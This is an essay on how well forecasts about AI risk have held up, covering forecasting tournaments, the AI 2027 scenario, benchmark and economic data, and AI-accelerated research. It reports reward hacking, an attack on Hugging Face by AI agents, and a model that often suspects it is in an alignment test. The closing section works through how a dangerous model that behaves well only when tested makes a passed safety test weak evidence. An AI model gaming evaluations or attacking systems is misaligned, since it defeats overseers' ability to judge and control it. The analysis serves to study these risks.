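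In comments on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that some risks can only be shown by logic before they appear. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a superhuman model could presumably think of it too. That is a good argument that deception is possible, but we can't tell from it how likely deception is. Another reader argued that Yudkowsky's institute doesn't deserve credit for predicting how today's models misbehave, because researchers had seen such behaviour before the institute existed. In a 1998 experiment, for example, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

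In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a longer reply on the same forum, the author accepts that the case for doom is unfalsifiable but adds that this doesn't make it wrong. The author thinks much of the disagreement comes from different priors. As in the adversarial collaboration, each side treats its own expectation as the default and wants the other to disprove it. The author leans towards the skeptics, partly from a distrust of long abstract arguments, and asks safety researchers for claims that could persuade people either way.

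Barnett and colleagues' own alternative implies a testable prediction. They think AI will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, so engineers can find and fix faults along the way. They suggest Microsoft is already at such a stage, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They credit this trial and error with making models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, each generation of models should do fewer seriously harmful things on the same tests, even as the models become more capable. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to count against that prediction. However, people noticed the attack and OpenAI tightened its security, which is how trial and error is supposed to work.

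The charge of unfalsifiability seems strongest against Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe. If a theory fits almost anything we might see before the catastrophe, the evidence so far can't have made it much more likely. But this argument doesn't justify near-certainty that catastrophe won't happen.

### How the forecasters of 2022 did

Forecasts about the next few years can at least be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance, three on standard tests of language models and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI did better on all four than most forecasters expected.

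| What happened | Superforecasters' probability (%) | Experts' probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise that favoured the experts by perhaps 2 or 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

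The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology but were closer to the truth only on AI, so their better forecasts there may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that the institute could score.

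Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, on average, did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than an individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. A forecast of no change would also be right about human extinction every time until it happened.

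*Introducing LEAP* describes a larger project that the Forecasting Research Institute has since started, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make new forecasts at regular intervals. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. In one of the first headline questions, participants predicted how the panel itself would later describe AI's progress. The institute at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the events themselves, and corrected this after readers complained. The two can differ because someone who expects rapid progress might still doubt that the panel will call it rapid.

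In 2026 the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeating a question makes it harder for forecasters to ignore their earlier answers.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

Kokotajlo has a longer forecasting record than most people in the debate. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the story for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander is hardly neutral, but Kokotajlo's opponents Narayanan and Kapoor also call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in *AI as Normal Technology*. They add that its predictions about social effects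 were mostly wrong, even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One impressive forecast is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember forecasts that came true better than those that failed.

The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, three members had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for the arrival of strong AGI, so the scenario was faster than any of them thought most likely. By that November, when the joint essay appeared in Asterisk, each median had moved two to four years later. In 2026 the team's forecasts for the automated coder moved earlier again. Revisions that always went the same way would be more worrying, though changes in both directions can look like indecision to outsiders.

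They also grade the scenario against events. By mid-2026 they thought the world was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The section on early 2026, which describes AI taking over programming, had held up well, but the section on mid-2026 had not. China had apparently not merged its AI projects under state control as the scenario predicted, the leading American companies were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public cares about AI. As in 2021, most of the wrong predictions were about people and governments.

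The forecast from their simplest model depends heavily on facts about the present. The model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated this at 2 in mid-2026, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI. He assumed that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

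But people disagree about today's uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. All else equal, the automated coder would be 33 months away with an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months away with an uplift of 4. People could narrow that range now by measuring how fast programmers work with and without AI.

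### From three years to eighty

People who point to a forecaster's record usually want to know about something further in the future than the record covers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear connection between forecasters' accuracy on its short-range questions and their views on extinction. Nobody knows the long-range answers yet, so this doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods.

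The next large set of questions can be resolved in 2030, which will show whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Eight years is still far shorter than the 78 years covered by the forecasts for 2100.

Forecasts probably become less reliable the further ahead they look. Extending current trends often works for short-range forecasts, but the main question about superintelligence is whether a trend will break. Kokotajlo's record suggests that skill may not transfer well between subjects either. He predicted how AI models would develop much better than how society would respond to them, and a forecast of extinction requires predicting both.

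Automated scoring has the same limitation. ForecastBench is a public contest in which AI systems and people make forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the contest's questions have answers so far, mostly those with the nearest dates.

### What had happened by late 2026

AI's abilities grew faster in 2026 than past trends suggested. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In its mid-2026 model, the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161, rising by 15 points a year. In November, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. At 15 points a year, that 13-point rise would have taken more than ten months.

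Other measures also jumped. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year, and the next two models exceeded both trends. The longest task in the test takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

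The two teams writing in Asterisk agreed that benchmarks like these might soon be saturated, and that part of their joint forecast looks good. They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, according to Anthropic, a Claude model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption about how long it must take to solve certain logic problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If mathematics counts as science, the teams' second prediction failed more than two years before the date they gave.

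Measured economic effects have been much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised America's GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share is rising gradually.

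*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both predicted roughly this combination of improving test results and gradual economic change, so it does little to show which theory is right. Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving, and the *AI 2027* team had agreed that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI arrived.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The theories differ more over whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that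 the world was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at the work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. The tasks AI can reliably complete in that work are much shorter than *AI 2027* or benchmark trends suggest, and the gap grew between June and October. He thinks benchmarks mislead because their makers choose tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

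Both may be right. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam had little data from that company. A model could also speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks, even if it can't manage a long one. But METR left some of its key findings out of the public version. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, the part outsiders would most like to check.

METR's result, if it holds up, is evidence against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI that improves itself to lead to superintelligence, but they wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if people build such AI. Partial acceleration with people still in charge doesn't meet that condition.

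Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two predictions that others can test directly: that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots trailed professional forecasters by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In a comparison covering May to August 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus found a gap of only 0.26 points, a statistical tie. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case the bots should now level off. If the bots pull clearly ahead instead, the forecasting prediction will have failed.

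The other camps' claims have fared unevenly:

- **Likely catastrophe.** Rapid progress supports the expectation that very powerful AI is coming, and agents that pursue goals nobody gave them make it harder to dismiss the danger. The claim that such AI would kill everyone remains untested.
- **Acceleration.** New results in mathematics support the hope that AI will speed up science. The economic data do not yet show the broad gains that would make each year of delay very costly. The Hugging Face attack is awkward for Andreessen's claim that AI is simply software that people control.
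- **Present harms.** This camp's claims about biased software and surveillance concern what is already happening, so the new results leave them where they were. Members who also doubted that AI would become much more capable have lost ground.

Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody had slowed things down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz's 2027 forecast can be given a Brier score, but Christiano's would need a probability first, because "might" is compatible with any outcome.

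### When a model suspects a test

Safety tests would be a natural way to decide between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky, but they work best when the model doesn't know it is being tested. Otherwise it may behave well only for the test, as a driver may slow down only for a speed camera.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

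Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous model that doesn't detect the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is five times as likely if the model is safe, so seeing one raises your confidence in its safety from 50% to 83%.

Suppose that a dangerous model suspects it is being tested 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass about 97% of the time (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2). The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.03, and a pass raises your confidence only from 50% to about 51%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the model would pass again for the same reason.

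These figures are invented and describe the worst case. A model may consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and a safe model may do this as often as a dangerous one. The calculation shows only how weak a pass is as evidence of safety when testers can't rule out that a dangerous model would also pass. A failure is still strong evidence of danger, because a safe model never fails in this example.

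Test awareness could also become an excuse for ignoring good news. Someone who says that every well-behaved model is only pretending has made their theory unfalsifiable in the way Barnett and colleagues describe. But researchers can test for pretence. They can compare a model's behaviour when it does and doesn't mention a test, though test awareness may not show up in what it writes. They can also make tests more like ordinary work, or look for the same misbehaviour in records of real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If the model behaves equally well in all these conditions, people who expected pretence should worry less.
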